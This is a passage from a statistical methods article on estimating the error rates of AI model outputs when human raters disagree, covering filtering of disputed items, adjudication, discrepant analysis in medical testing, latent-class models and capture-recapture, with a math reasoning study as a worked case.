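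Older research on offensive language supports the distinction. In *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021), classifiers trained on comments with high or fairly high agreement did best, even when tested on comments that divided raters. But their scores dropped sharply on these comments, so a test set without them would have made the classifiers look much better than they were. Filtering training data has drawbacks too. Bazaid and Zubiaga trained models on the proportion of raters who called a comment sexist, which brought them closer to the raters on contested comments but further from them on unanimous ones. A reward model trained without disputed steps may likewise learn little about subtle mistakes.

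If Uesato and colleagues had dropped disputed items from the evaluation too, the rate they reported would have been the share of items that both raters flagged divided by the share on which they agreed.

| Model | Average of raters | Solutions dropped | Rate after dropping them |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT+ORM-RL | 3.4% | 6.8% | 0.0% |
| SFT+PRM-RL | 3.8% | 6.6% | 0.5% |
| Few-shot+ORM-RL | 5.5% | 5.8% | 2.8% |
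| SFT | 11.4% | 13.2% | 5.5% |
| Few-shot+Final-Answer RL | 12.4% | 20.7% | 2.6% |

The headline model would have had a perfect score. The model in the last row, which has the highest average error rate of the five, would have moved ahead of two others, with less than half the SFT model's error rate. It would have gained the most because raters found its solutions the hardest to agree on. Its training rewarded only the final answer, so confusing reasoning may be the very fault the study needed to measure.

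### When filtering is defensible

Filtering removes real defects. No one can say whether a model answered a garbled question correctly, and labels from someone who didn't read the items are worse than no labels. *PADMÉ* (2026) also gives evidence that filtering leaves more than trivial items. Its filter mostly removed pairs of outputs on which people had split, but the raters' average confidence in the remaining pairs was only 1.51 out of 2. This is reassuring for tasks where people know when they are unsure, but less so for rare errors, which they can overlook with full confidence.

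Dropping disputed items is defensible only under fairly strict conditions. The team has to fix its criteria before seeing any results, since in the worked case a team that tries each rule in turn can get anything from 1.0% to 11.4%. Whoever applies the criteria shouldn't know which model produced an item, because they could excuse a favoured model's mistakes by calling them "ambiguous". Where possible, they should judge the question rather than the answer. If a math problem is ambiguous, the team can drop it for every model and still compare them on the same problems.

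Even a blind rule fixed in advance can treat models unequally. It would have done so in the math study, where the dropped share ranges from 5.8% to 20.7% across models. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) found that people agreed much more when comparing three systems of clearly different quality than when comparing six that included several of similar quality. Dropping disputed items may therefore remove the most data from the comparisons where small differences matter most.

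A report should give the number of items excluded for each model and the reason for each exclusion. It should also give the error rate with all disputed items counted as sound, and again with all of them counted as errors. In the worked case, these rates are 1.6% ("both of two") and 8.5% ("either of two"). A team that publishes only the filtered rate of 1.7% leaves out 14 items, more than four times as many as the three it counted as errors.

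## Does adjudication give the true rate?

*Adjudication* means sending disputed items to a further judge whose decision is final. In the worked case, a team can adjudicate the 14 disputed items instead of dropping them from the sample.

The cheapest form of adjudication asks a third ordinary rater to break each tie. Another gives the decision to someone more senior. For example, *Automated Scoring of Chromogenic Media for Detection of Methicillin-Resistant Staphylococcus aureus* compared image-analysis software with laboratory technologists at detecting a drug-resistant bacterium on culture plates. When the software and the technologist disagreed, a supervisor or laboratory director reviewed the image. A panel can also discuss an item until it reaches a decision, or the original raters can read each other's reasons and label the item again. Discussion lets a rater who overlooked something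 correct the mistake, but a confident rater can also talk a hesitant one out of a correct label.

### What an adjudicator can repair

The two raters in the worked case disagree on 6.9% of items, which come from two sources:

disputed errors = 0.03 × 2 × 0.70 × 0.30 = 1.26%

disputed sound items = 0.97 × 2 × 0.03 × 0.97 = 5.65%

Most disputed items contain no error, so the adjudicator mostly dismisses false flags. If the adjudicator is never wrong, the final rate is the 1.56% of items that both raters flagged plus the 1.26% that are disputed errors, or 2.8%. That is far closer to the true 3% than one rater's 5.0%, and it takes only 14 extra judgements. The shortfall comes mostly from errors that both raters missed, which the adjudicator never sees.

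The shortfall grows when some errors are hard to spot. Suppose every rater catches the obvious half of the errors, but each catches only 40% of the subtle half. Average sensitivity is still 70%, but both raters now miss the same 36% of the subtle errors, and a perfect adjudicator gets a rate of only 2.5%.

Real adjudicators also make mistakes, probably more often on disputed items than on ordinary ones. The next table shows how the final rate depends on their rulings when the true rate is 3%.

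| Adjudicator of the disputed items | All errors equally hard | Half the errors subtle |
|---|---|---|
| Is never wrong | 2.8% | 2.5% |
| Is as accurate as the two raters | 2.6% | 2.3% |
| Upholds 90% of correct flags and 10% of false ones | 3.3% | 3.0% |
| Upholds 80% of correct flags and 30% of false ones | 4.3% | 4.1% |
| Tosses a coin | 5.0% | 5.0% |

Settling disputes by coin toss gives the same expected rate as averaging the two raters' rates, because both methods count half of the disputed items as errors. Upholding false flags distorts the rate most, since disputed sound items outnumber disputed errors by more than four to one. The third row shows exactly 3.0% only because wrongly upheld flags happen to offset the errors that nobody caught.

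### The mistakes that both raters make

Medical researchers call this design *discrepant analysis* or *discrepant resolution*. They use it to evaluate a new test against an older one that is also imperfect. They run both tests on everyone, apply a better test only where the results differ, and treat the corrected results as the truth. Hadgu criticised the practice in 1996 and Miller in 1998. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advises against it in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), calling it "just a more complicated wrong solution" to the problem of an imperfect comparison test.

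In the FDA's example, 51 of 220 people have the condition. The new test and the older one give different results for nine people, and a perfect third test shows that the new test is right about eight of them. But both tests are wrong about seven other people, missing six who have the condition and giving a positive result for one who doesn't.

| | Before resolving disputes | After resolving disputes | Truth |
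|---|---|---|---|
| People counted as having the condition | 44 (by the older test) | 46 | 51 |
| Sensitivity of the new test | 90.9% (agreement with the older test) | 97.8% | 86.3% |

Resolving the disputes raises the count from 44 to 46, which is closer to the true number, but most of the shortfall remains. It also makes the new test look much better than it is, because people whom both tests missed still count as healthy.

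Agreement between the two tests rises from 95.9% to 99.5% after the revision. This isn't evidence of accuracy, because the revision can turn disagreements into agreements but never the reverse. The FDA points out that even revising by coin flip would raise the figure. Similarly, when an AI team reports high agreement "after adjudication", the adjudication could hardly have lowered the figure.

Laboratories still retest only the disputed results. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* reports further tests on 62 discrepant results, after which positive agreement rose to 95.3%. In *Inter-platform agreement and diagnostic performance of the automated LIAISON® chemiluminescence immunoassay*, two tests for pneumonia bacteria disagreed on 47 of 318 patients. When the researchers repeated one of the two tests on the disputed samples,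 16 disagreements disappeared. According to the FDA, such repeats give no useful information about a test's performance. The equivalent in labelling is to ask the same raters to recheck the items they disagreed on.

Investigating disputes is still worthwhile for learning what went wrong. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* reports the results of such an investigation but calculates the test's performance from the original, unresolved data.

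### Checking items on which raters agree

The remedy is to send the adjudicator a random sample of the agreed items as well. The FDA gives two conditions for an unbiased estimate of a test's accuracy: the final judge must be a reference standard (the best available method for establishing the truth), and that judge must check at least some of the agreed cases. The same conditions apply to an error rate. Each error in the sample then has to count for more than one item, because it stands for others that nobody checked. If the adjudicator checks every item that at least one rater flagged and one in *k* of the rest, the estimate is

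error rate = (confirmed errors among flagged items + k × errors found in the sample) / all items

Suppose the raters label 2,000 items and half the errors are subtle. On average, at least one rater flags 164 items, including 49 of the 60 real errors. The other 11 errors are somewhere among the 1,836 items that both raters passed. If the adjudicator checks all the flagged items and a quarter of the rest, the sample contains 2.7 errors on average, and each counts as four:

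(49.2 + 4 × 2.7) / 2,000 = 3.0%

This takes about 620 expert judgements instead of 2,000. The standard error is 0.48 percentage points, compared with 0.38 if the expert had judged everything. But the estimate now depends heavily on a few items, because each missed error in the sample adds 0.2 points to it. About one sample in 15 will contain no missed errors, and the estimate will then be about as low as if the expert had judged only the flagged items.

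Finding no errors in a small check is therefore weak evidence that the raters' agreement can be trusted. With 200 items, a team might recheck 20 that both raters passed. In this example, nearly nine out of ten such checks would find nothing wrong, even though the raters together miss 18% of all errors.

The adjudicator should also check all the items that both raters flagged. There are only about three in the worked case, so this adds little work, and it guards against miscounting sound items that tend to attract flags. Suppose one sound item in ten is borderline, and each rater flags borderline items 25% of the time. If raters flag the other sound items only 0.6% of the time, their specificity is still 97%. But both raters now flag the same sound item often enough that a perfect adjudicator who sees only disputes reports an error rate of 3.3%, above the true rate. If an ordinary third rater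 breaks the ties instead, the reported rate is 3.9%.

### Preventable deaths and the choice of judge

A formula can assume a perfect adjudicator, but it may be hard to find anyone whose rulings other competent judges would repeat. The best-known evidence comes from hospitals. In 1999, the Institute of Medicine reported that medical errors kill 44,000 to 98,000 patients a year in US hospitals. The research behind such figures relies on doctors who read patients' records and judge whether better care would have prevented a death.

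Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer examined these judgements in a 2001 study of 111 deaths at seven Veterans Affairs hospitals. The reviewing doctors judged that optimal care could have prevented 22.7% of the deaths, and rated 6% as "probably or definitely preventable", according to KFF Health News' *JAMA Report Says IOM Medical Errors Study Overestimated Number of Deadly Mistakes*. After allowing for the reviewers' unreliability and for how long the patients would otherwise have lived, Hayward and Hofer estimated that 0.5% of the patients would have survived for three months in good condition with optimal care.

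That fall comes partly from correcting for unreliable reviewers and partly from narrowing the definition of a preventable death to patients who would otherwise have lived at least three months. Leape (2001), in *How Many Medical Error Deaths Are There Really?*, called the narrower definition ethically indefensible, because an error matters even if the patient is already dying. Leape had worked on both the Institute's report and one of the studies behind it, and noted that the 6% was close to that study's 8%.

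*Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals* (Manaseki-Holland, Lilford, Hofer and colleagues, 2016) reanalyzes the 383 reviews of the same 111 deaths to isolate the effect of unreliability. Doctors had rated the death probably or definitely preventable in 8.6% of the reviews. Only 23% of the variation in ratings reflected differences between the deaths. Another 17% arose because some reviewers were harsher than others, and the remaining 60% was inconsistency from one review to the next. The researchers then estimated how a typical reviewer would rate each death without this noise, and the share rated probably or definitely preventable fell below 1%.

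This result shows that a second reviewer would disagree with most of the original ratings of "preventable", but it is weaker evidence about how many deaths were preventable. The model treats a rating that few others share as noise, yet a lone reviewer may have spotted a mistake that the rest missed. It also can't remove a bias that all the reviewers share. Leape suspected that many of them wanted to show that errors were less common than the Institute had claimed. The sample was also small and unrepresentative, and 49 of the 111 deaths were reviewed only once. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues themselves argue strongly against using such ratings to count preventable deaths.

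Adding a third reviewer doesn't solve the problem. Hayward, Heisler and colleagues (2007) simulated a majority vote of three equally unreliable reviewers and found that it could overstate the rate of preventable deaths by 50% to 100%, compared with a panel of 50. In the worked case, a majority of three instead slightly understates the rate. The results probably differ because many deaths are borderline, so two reviewers can easily make the same doubtful call, as in the example of borderline items above. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues calculate that a hospital would need to average about 12 independent reviews to make a reliable decision about one death.

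Discussion can make a panel look more reliable than it is. In one experiment, 13 physicians reviewed 95 records of patients with dangerous laboratory results, discussed their differences in pairs and then rated the records again. The reliability of their ratings of whether medical care had caused the problem rose from 0.46 to 0.71 within pairs (1 would be perfect), but only from 0.36 to 0.40 between physicians from different pairs. Each pair had mostly settled on its own view. A team that relies on panels should therefore give some items to two separate panels and compare their decisions, because agreement within one panel is weak evidence that another would decide the same way.

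Training also has limits. The reviewers in *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios* had training, a standard form and access to expert advice, but their judgements were only moderately reliable.

### What the adjudicator should not know

An adjudicator who can see the earlier labels may be biased towards them, an effect called *anchoring*. Medical researchers guard against it by *blinding*, or hiding information that could sway a judgement. According to *Binary diagnostic tests*, the person who determines whether a patient has a disease must not know the result of the test being evaluated.

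This rule is easy to break with automated judges, because their verdicts are often already on the screen. In Ravikumar's study of film and product recommendations, the labelling form showed human raters the automated judge's verdict. Ravikumar later had 59 items relabelled with the verdict hidden, and 94.9% of the labels stayed the same. This is weak evidence that the verdict had little influence, because the new form also listed some different catalogue entries and, by Ravikumar's calculation, the check had only a 35% chance of detecting a ten-point effect.

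An earlier mistake in the same study had clearer consequences. The annotator looked for each recommended title in a short list of catalogue entries, which the software under test had produced. If the software missed the right entry, the annotator couldn't see it either. The software therefore appeared to find every title that was there, even in the catalogue where it made the most mistakes. Ravikumar discarded those labels and built the lists another way.

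An adjudicator who receives only disputed items knows, even without labels, that somebody objected to each one. Reviewers of hospital deaths have a similar problem because they know that every patient died. Kobewka, van Walraven and colleagues (2017), in *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital*, warn that this hindsight may make a lapse in care look like the cause of death when it wasn't. Mixing the disputed items with the sample of agreed ones, in random order and without labels, hides which are which. If the raters' reasons would help, the adjudicator can rule once before reading them and again afterwards, and the team can record both rulings.

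As with filtering, whoever rules on a disputed item shouldn't know which model produced it. Uesato and colleagues resolved disagreements themselves in the set of 162 solutions they used to choose between versions of a reward model. They didn't do this for the published trace error rates. It would have been feasible, since the raters disagreed on only about 220 solutions across the ten models. But the raters disagreed on every flagged solution from the headline model, so whoever ruled on them could have produced any rate from 0% to 6.8%. Even honest researchers would have been poor judges of these solutions if they knew their best model had produced them.

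Large clinical trials often have a *clinical events committee*, a central group of experts that decides whether each reported heart attack or stroke meets the trial's definition. Ideally, its members don't know which treatment a patient received. Such a committee is useful for comparisons because adjudication can preserve more of the difference between two rates. With raters like those in the worked case, true rates of 3% and 6% give a measured gap of 2.0 points with a single rater and 2.7 points with two raters and a perfect adjudicator.

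Evidence that these committees improve results in practice is scarcer. *Accuracy of Event Rate and Effect Size Estimation in Major Cardiovascular Trials* compared trials' results with the effects their planners had expected. Results tended to be closer to expectations in trials with a committee, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is a very indirect test, because a forecast can be wrong for many reasons unrelated to how well doctors classify heart attacks. A direct test would check whether the estimated treatment effect changes when the committee's decisions replace those of the doctors at each hospital.

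Blinding doesn't help with errors that never reach the adjudicator. Suppose two models both have a true error rate of 3%, but one makes only obvious errors and the other makes only subtle ones that each rater catches 40% of the time. After perfect, blind adjudication of the disputes, their measured rates would be 3.1% and 2.0%, so the second model would seem safer because its errors are harder to see.

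### Written rules and differences of value

Adjudication works best when a written rule settles the question and raters disagree only because someone misread the item or the rule. In the math study, a major mistake is a step that contains an incorrect statement or has to be undone before the solution can succeed. Under that rule, the "2 days in a day" step is an error. The blank step that one rater flagged is not, because it contains no statement and doesn't have to be undone. In both cases, an adjudicator who applies the rule carefully is correcting a rater's mistake, and most competent people would rule the same way.

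A panel's decisions can be more reproducible on some questions than on others. In *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible*, a committee reviewed the same hospital records twice. Its decisions about whether medical care had harmed a patient were reproducible, but its decisions about whether the harm was preventable were only fairly so. The committee also found more harmful events on the second reading, so even a good panel can miss some the first time.

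Preventability is harder to judge because it requires guessing what would have happened under different care, and doctors disagree about what good care would have been. Hayward told Patient Safety Alert in *New report confirms quality problems are extensive* (2001) that many of the "errors" in the study of 111 deaths were differences of opinion about difficult decisions in very sick patients. Two senior doctors may therefore rule differently on the same case.

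The same is true when raters disagree about whether a chatbot's reply is offensive. An adjudicator can decide what a company's policy means if the company has given them that authority. But if the team wants to know how many people would object, it needs the split between raters, which adjudication would erase.

A team can find out which situation it is in by having a second adjudicator rule on a sample of the disputed items without seeing the first one's rulings. If the two nearly always agree, the rulings probably follow from the rule. If they often disagree, the final rate depends on who adjudicated, and the team should report the rate under each adjudicator's rulings.

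## Can the true rate be estimated when nobody knows the right answers?

The corrections described so far need someone who knows the right answers, either to measure the raters' accuracy or to settle disputes. A *latent-class model* avoids this need by treating each item's true status as unobserved ("latent") and estimating the error rate and rater accuracies that best explain how often each combination of labels occurs. It can work well, but only under strong assumptions, and the labels often don't show when those assumptions fail.

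### Label patterns as a mixture

Any combination of labels can arise in two ways, because the item is either an error or sound. Suppose the first two of three raters flag an item and the third passes it. Write *r* for the true error rate, *s* for a rater's sensitivity and *f* for the false positive rate. The probability of this pattern is

r × s₁ × s₂ × (1 − s₃) + (1 − r) × f₁ × f₂ × (1 − f₃)

Multiplying the raters' probabilities together assumes *conditional independence*, meaning that once an item's true status is fixed, one rater's mistake says nothing about another's.

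In the worked case, the two parts are 0.44% and 0.08%, so errors account for 84% of the items with this pattern. Among items that only one particular rater flags, 6% are errors. To calculate such a probability for every item, the team would need to know the error rate and the raters' accuracy. It could calculate those directly if it knew which items were errors, but it doesn't know that either.

### One round of the Dawid-Skene algorithm

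Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed going back and forth between the two. They called the procedure "slow but sure". It has four steps:

1. Guess each item's status, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true, and calculate the error rate and each rater's sensitivity and false positive rate.
3. Put these numbers into the mixture formula to get the probability that each item is an error.
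4. Recalculate the rates, counting an item with a probability of 90% as 0.9 of an error and 0.1 of a sound item. Return to step 3 until the numbers stop changing.

*Estimation of test error rates, disease prevalence and relative risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) includes a table of real data on which to try this. Three radiologists read the chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills, looking for thickening of the lining of the lungs.

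| Who reported thickening | Men | Majority vote | Probability of thickening after step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1,513 | No | 0.03% |
| Only the first | 23 | No | 10% |
| Only the second | 59 | No | 2% |
| Only the third | 21 | No | 10% |
| First and second | 12 | Yes | 90% |
| First and third | 19 | Yes | 98% |
| Second and third | 11 | Yes | 90% |
| All three | 34 | Yes | 99.97% |

By majority vote, 76 men (4.5%) have thickening. The first radiologist reported thickening in 65 of them, a sensitivity of 86%, and in 23 of the other 1,616 men, a false positive rate of 1.4%. The second radiologist has a sensitivity of 75% and a false positive rate of 3.7%, and the third has 84% and 1.3%. The second radiologist's reports therefore get less weight, so a man reported only by the second radiologist has a 2% probability of thickening instead of 10%.

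In step 4, the probabilities add up to 79.7 men, so the rate rises to 4.7%. The first radiologist's sensitivity falls to 83%, because under the majority vote every lone report counted as wrong. Further rounds give a rate of 5.4% and sensitivities of 77%, 64% and 75%. Walter and Irwig report a standard error of 2.3 percentage points for that rate, but the usual large-sample formula gives about 0.8 for these counts. The standard error would be 0.55 points if the men's true status were known.

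### Counting facts and unknowns

A latent-class model can estimate only as many unknown numbers as the labels provide independent shares. Two raters' yes-or-no labels sort items into four groups, but the four shares must add up to 100%, so only three are independent. The true rate and two accuracy figures for each rater make five unknowns.

| Design | Facts | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| One rater, one model | 1 | 3 |
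| Two raters, one model | 3 | 5 |
| Three raters, one model | 7 | 7 |
| Four raters, one model | 15 | 9 |
| Two raters, two models, same rater accuracy on both | 6 | 6 |

With two raters and one model, adding more items doesn't determine the true rate, even if the team knows that the raters are equally accurate. In the worked case with unlimited items, each rater flags 5.0% of items, and both flag the same 1.56%. These figures would result from a true rate of 1.4% if the raters catch every error and flag 3.6% of sound items, or from a true rate of 16% if they catch 31% of errors and never flag a sound item. Any true rate in between is also possible, given a suitable level of rater accuracy.

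The reason is that two raters' agreement reveals only a product. If the raters' mistakes are independent, the earlier formula for kappa implies that

share both flag − (measured rate)² = r(1 − r)J²

Two raters' agreement beyond chance is not enough to estimate the error rate, because many errors with poor raters can give the same value as few errors with good ones. Adding a third rater separates these cases because it adds a count of how often all three flag the same item.

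Ratings from three raters provide exactly as many independent quantities as the model has to estimate, so the model usually fits perfectly even if its assumptions are false. Adding a fourth rater leaves six extra quantities for checking the fit.

Even then, every solution has a mirror image that fits the labels equally well but swaps errors with sound items, a problem called *label switching*. The worked case's labels would look the same if 97% of items were errors and the raters flagged 3% of the errors and 70% of the sound items. Swartz, Haitovsky and colleagues (2004) note in *Bayesian identifiability and misclassification in multinomial data* that constraints can deal with this kind of ambiguity. The usual constraint is that raters flag a larger share of errors than of sound items, which is safe unless a rater has completely misread the instructions.

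### Two raters and two models

Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed that two raters are enough if they judge two groups with different true rates. They applied the method to two skin tests for tuberculosis, given to 555 people in a school district and 1,322 at a sanatorium. The estimated infection rates were 2.7% and 72%, and the tests missed an estimated 3.4% and 3.1% of infections. The study that supplied the sanatorium data had also reported results for 362 patients with laboratory-proven tuberculosis, of whom the tests missed 3.0% and 3.3%. The close match is encouraging, but the check isn't fully independent. Conditions were also favorable, since both tests were far more accurate than most raters of AI outputs and the two groups had very different infection rates.

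The equivalent in AI evaluation is to have the same raters judge a good model and a bad one. For two equally accurate raters, the mixture formulas reduce to a straight line:

share both flag = (s + f) × measured rate − s × f

Each model gives one point on the line. Two points determine the slope and intercept, which give the sensitivity and the false positive rate.

However, the raters must be equally accurate on both models' outputs. That is doubtful, because raters' thresholds can shift when errors become rare and a better model's remaining errors may be harder to spot. Automated judges have a similar problem. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026), changing the prompt or the language model shifted the labels by 12 to 85 percentage points. According to the paper, labelling errors related to the variable under study bias the results,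 however accurate the labels are on average. For example, if a judge is more lenient towards one model's style, the two points lie on different lines.

### A handful of items decides the estimate

Using three raters removes the need for a second model, but the estimate then relies on how often all three flag the same item, which is hard to measure when errors are rare. In the worked case with 200 items, all three raters flag about two items on average. Of the two extreme explanations above, the one with a true rate of 1.4% predicts about three such items, and the one with a true rate of 16% predicts about one. The estimate therefore depends on whether the count is one, two or three.

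The next table shows how much. In every row, 18 of the 200 items have a flag from exactly one rater, and another five have flags from two or three raters. Each row differs from the one above it by a single label. The calculation assumes that the three raters are equally accurate, which makes estimation easier.

| Flagged by all three | Flagged by exactly two | Majority vote | Estimated sensitivity | Estimated true rate |
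|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2.5% | 86% | 2.3% |
| 2 | 3 | 2.5% | 71% | 2.8% |
| 1 | 4 | 2.5% | 45% | 5.5% |
| 0 | 5 | 2.5% | 19% | about 24% |

If one rater passes one item instead of flagging it, the latent-class estimate of the rate can double. Nearly 40% of samples of this size will contain at most one item that all three raters flag. The majority vote is slightly biased, but such chance events don't affect it. With 2,000 items, which require 6,000 labels, the latent-class estimate becomes usable, with a standard error of about 0.6 points if all the assumptions hold.

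*Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues, 2019) describes the same difficulty in crowdsourced labelling, where the joint labels of three raters are hard to estimate from limited data. The paper's alternative uses only pairs of raters, but its guarantee requires that, for each label, the pool includes a rater who almost never gives that label wrongly. For "not an error", that rater would have to miss hardly any errors, and a team that could count on having such a rater would need the model less.

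### What the math study's labels imply

Uesato and colleagues published only the average and joint rates of two raters for each model. For the headline model, the raters flagged 3.4% of solutions on average and none jointly, so agreement beyond chance is

0 − 0.034² = −0.0012

Under the statistical model, this quantity can't be below zero if the raters are better than guessing. The closest fit is therefore zero, which would mean either that the evaluated model made no errors or that the raters couldn't recognise them. If the evaluated model made no reasoning errors and each rater wrongly flagged 3.4% of about 190 solutions at random, there would be an 80% chance of no joint flags. A flawless model and slightly careless raters would therefore be likely to produce labels like those behind the published 3.4%.

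The absence of joint flags among the 190 solutions limits how many errors there could be, but it doesn't show that the model was flawless, because two raters who each miss many errors will seldom flag the same one. If raters jointly flagged more than 1.6% of such solutions in the long run, a set of 190 would contain no joint flags less than 5% of the time. If each rater catches a share s of the errors, both catch at least s² of them (more if some errors are easier to catch than others), so the true rate is at most about 1.6% divided by s². That limit is 1.9% if s is 90%, 3.2% if it is 70% and 6.3% if it is 50%. If the raters caught most errors, the model's true trace error rate was probably no higher than the published one, but if they missed half, it could be almost twice as high.

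Pairing models as Hui and Walter suggest doesn't settle the matter. These are the results for three pairs, before ruling out impossible values.

| Pair of models | Sensitivity | False positive rate | True rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT+ORM-RL and SFT | 56% | 3.6% | −0.4% and 15% |
| SFT+ORM-RL and Few-shot+Final-Answer RL | 19% | 4.1% | −4.9% and 55% |
| Few-shot+ORM-RL and SFT | 39% | −1.4% | 17% and 32% |

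The SFT model's true rate is 15% in one row and 32% in another. If each rater were equally accurate on every model, all the points would lie near one line, and models with similar averages would have similar joint rates. The SFT and Few-shot+Final-Answer RL models have averages of 11.4% and 12.4%, but the raters jointly flagged about nine solutions from the first and four from the second. Chance or harder-to-judge solutions could explain that difference. Either way, there are too few labels to support a Hui-Walter estimate.

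### When raters share blind spots

Conditional independence is the assumption most likely to fail, because subtle errors are hard for every rater to spot. Raters then agree more often than independent raters would, which raises the model's estimate of their accuracy. The next table shows the results of applying the three-rater model to the worked case with unlimited items, so none of the bias comes from chance. The true rate is 3% and the average sensitivity is 70% in every row.

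| Raters' mistakes | Majority vote | Latent-class estimate of the rate | Latent-class estimate of sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2.6% | 3.0% | 70% |
| Half the errors are subtle (raters catch 45% of them and 95% of the others) | 2.4% | 2.2% | 86% |
| A tenth of sound items are borderline (raters flag 25% of them and 0.6% of the others) | 3.9% | 6.3% | 57% |

The latent-class model gives the exact true rate when its assumption holds, but it is less accurate than a simple majority vote in the other two cases. Borderline sound items distort its estimate the most. Because sound items are common, borderline ones with two or three flags make up about 1.5% of all items, compared with 2.4% for real errors with that many flags, and the model cannot tell the two groups apart.

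Adding raters can help with errors that are hard to spot, since an item that 45 of 100 raters flag clearly differs from one that three flag, but it can't help with errors that look sound to everyone. If the true error rate is 3% and raters flag a third of the errors no more often than they flag sound items, the model will estimate a rate of 2% with any number of raters. Automated judges can also share blind spots. In an earlier example, all 32 language models labelled some test items differently from the human reference, and a latent-class model would treat those unanimous labels as almost certainly correct.

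Simulations of medical tests show the same kind of bias. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated four tests in 504 scenarios, with 1,000 data sets for each. Two of the tests tended to miss the same patients, but the fitted model assumed that the tests' errors were independent. It overestimated those two tests' sensitivity by a median of 9 percentage points and by up to about 40, and it tended to underestimate how common the disease was. Its 95% intervals for the two sensitivities contained the true value about 18% of the time. With 5,000 patients this fell to 5%, because a larger sample narrows the interval around the biased estimate.

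Checking the model's fit was a poor safeguard. The most sensitive check detected a problem in 74% of data sets, and in 59% of those with 500 patients. It flagged the dependent pair of tests only 12% of the time and wrongly flagged the two independent tests 65% of the time. The model's estimates usually shift to fit the strongest agreement, which tends to come from the dependent pair, so the mismatch appears elsewhere. Paul Albert and Lori Dodd warned in 2004 that models with different assumptions about dependence can fit the same results almost equally well but give different accuracy estimates.

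A model that ignores dependence between raters can underrate the best one. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* (Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues, 2023) simulated data sets of 500 people, half of them infected. Four similar blood tests tended to miss the same infections, while a fifth test, a laboratory culture, was independent of them and almost never gave a false positive. A model that ignored the dependence underestimated the culture's specificity, and its intervals contained the true value only 8% of the time. When the culture alone detected an infection, the model tended to count the result as a false positive. In the same way, a model could count the errors that only one careful rater catches as false positives.

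None of these simulations had a true rate below 20%, so their exact figures don't apply to rare errors. The table above suggests that shared false flags, which matter less when a disease is common, would be the bigger problem there.

### Difficulty terms, priors and partial verification

One remedy is to let the model include the difficulty of each item. Keddie and colleagues gave every person a hidden value *d*, drawn from a normal distribution, and let it shift the sensitivity of all four blood tests together:

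sensitivity for this person = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × d))

When *b* is zero, the tests are independent. In the simulation, *b* was 1 and the median sensitivity was 65%, so sensitivity ranged from 48% to 78% for the middle half of infected people. When the model included this term, the intervals for the culture's specificity contained the true value 97% of the time. The most general version, with a second term for uninfected people, had computational problems in 3% to 13% of data sets. Keddie and colleagues recommend allowing for dependence even when researchers aren't sure it exists, because doing so reduces precision only slightly if there is none. But that advice assumes more than three raters, because the labels from three can determine at most seven unknowns, and *b* would be an eighth.

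In *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026) tested a different remedy, adding a separate term to the model for each pair of dependent tests. They simulated 36 scenarios, most of them based on real studies of HIV, leishmaniasis and childhood tuberculosis. The terms substantially reduced the bias where there was any, but didn't always remove it. In the tuberculosis scenarios with 2,000 children, the model still overestimated one test's sensitivity by 7 to 13 points, even though the researchers had specified which tests were dependent. When the dependent pairs aren't known, researchers can include a term for every pair and use *shrinkage priors*, which pull unneeded terms towards zero. This worked about as well when only infected people's results were dependent, but when uninfected people's results were dependent too, 22%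 of the fits did not converge.

Ordinary priors can also supply missing information if they are based on real evidence. *Statistical Models of Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2020) describes free software for the Dawid-Skene model. Its default priors are weak. One assumes that raters are right 60% of the time and carries the weight of eight imaginary items of each kind. The other assumes that errors and sound items are equally common and carries the weight of six more items. These defaults are reasonable for balanced categories but not for rare errors. Even if the true status of all 200 items in the worked case were known, they would raise the estimated error rate from 3.0% to 4.4% and lower estimated specificity from 97% to 95.5%. A team with rare errors should replace them with figures from its own verified sound items.

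The software also has versions that share information between raters. One assumes all raters are equally accurate, while another lets them differ but pulls each rater's estimated accuracy towards the group's average. Either would suit a pool like the one in the math study, where a separate sensitivity and false positive rate for each of the 21 raters would mean 42 unknowns.

The most reliable addition is a limited number of right answers. Walter, in *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity*, considers the common situation in which doctors confirm a diagnosis only for people with at least one positive test. An AI team does the same when an expert checks every item that a rater flagged. The expert removes the false flags, which leaves only the errors that both raters missed. *Capture-recapture*, a method that Walter and Irwig describe for breast cancer screening, estimates their number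 from the overlap between the raters:

errors missed by both = (caught only by the first × caught only by the second) / caught by both

Among 2,000 items in the worked case, both raters catch about 29 of the 60 errors, and each catches another 12.6 alone. The formula gives 5.4 missed errors, which is correct. If half the errors are subtle, as in the table above, it gives 2.4 missed errors instead of the actual 9, so the estimated rate is 2.7%. That is much closer to the true 3% than the latent-class model's 2.2%, and it uses two raters instead of three. Having the expert also check a random sample of the items that both raters passed would remove the need to assume independence.

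Capture-recapture would give no usable estimate for the headline model in the math study, because the two raters flagged none of the same solutions. An expert's decisions about the 13 disputed solutions would not change that. To estimate the error rate, an expert would have to check some of the roughly 177 solutions that neither rater flagged.

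## How uncertain is a rate based on a handful of errors?

Even if an expert labeled every item correctly, an error rate measured on 200 items would depend on which 200 were sampled. To isolate this sampling error, we assume for now that every label is correct.

### What a 95% interval promises

A method for computing 95% confidence intervals is meant to produce intervals that contain the true rate in 95% of repeated samples. The method's *coverage* is the percentage of samples in which they actually do. A single interval either contains the true rate or doesn't, and nobody can tell which by looking at it.

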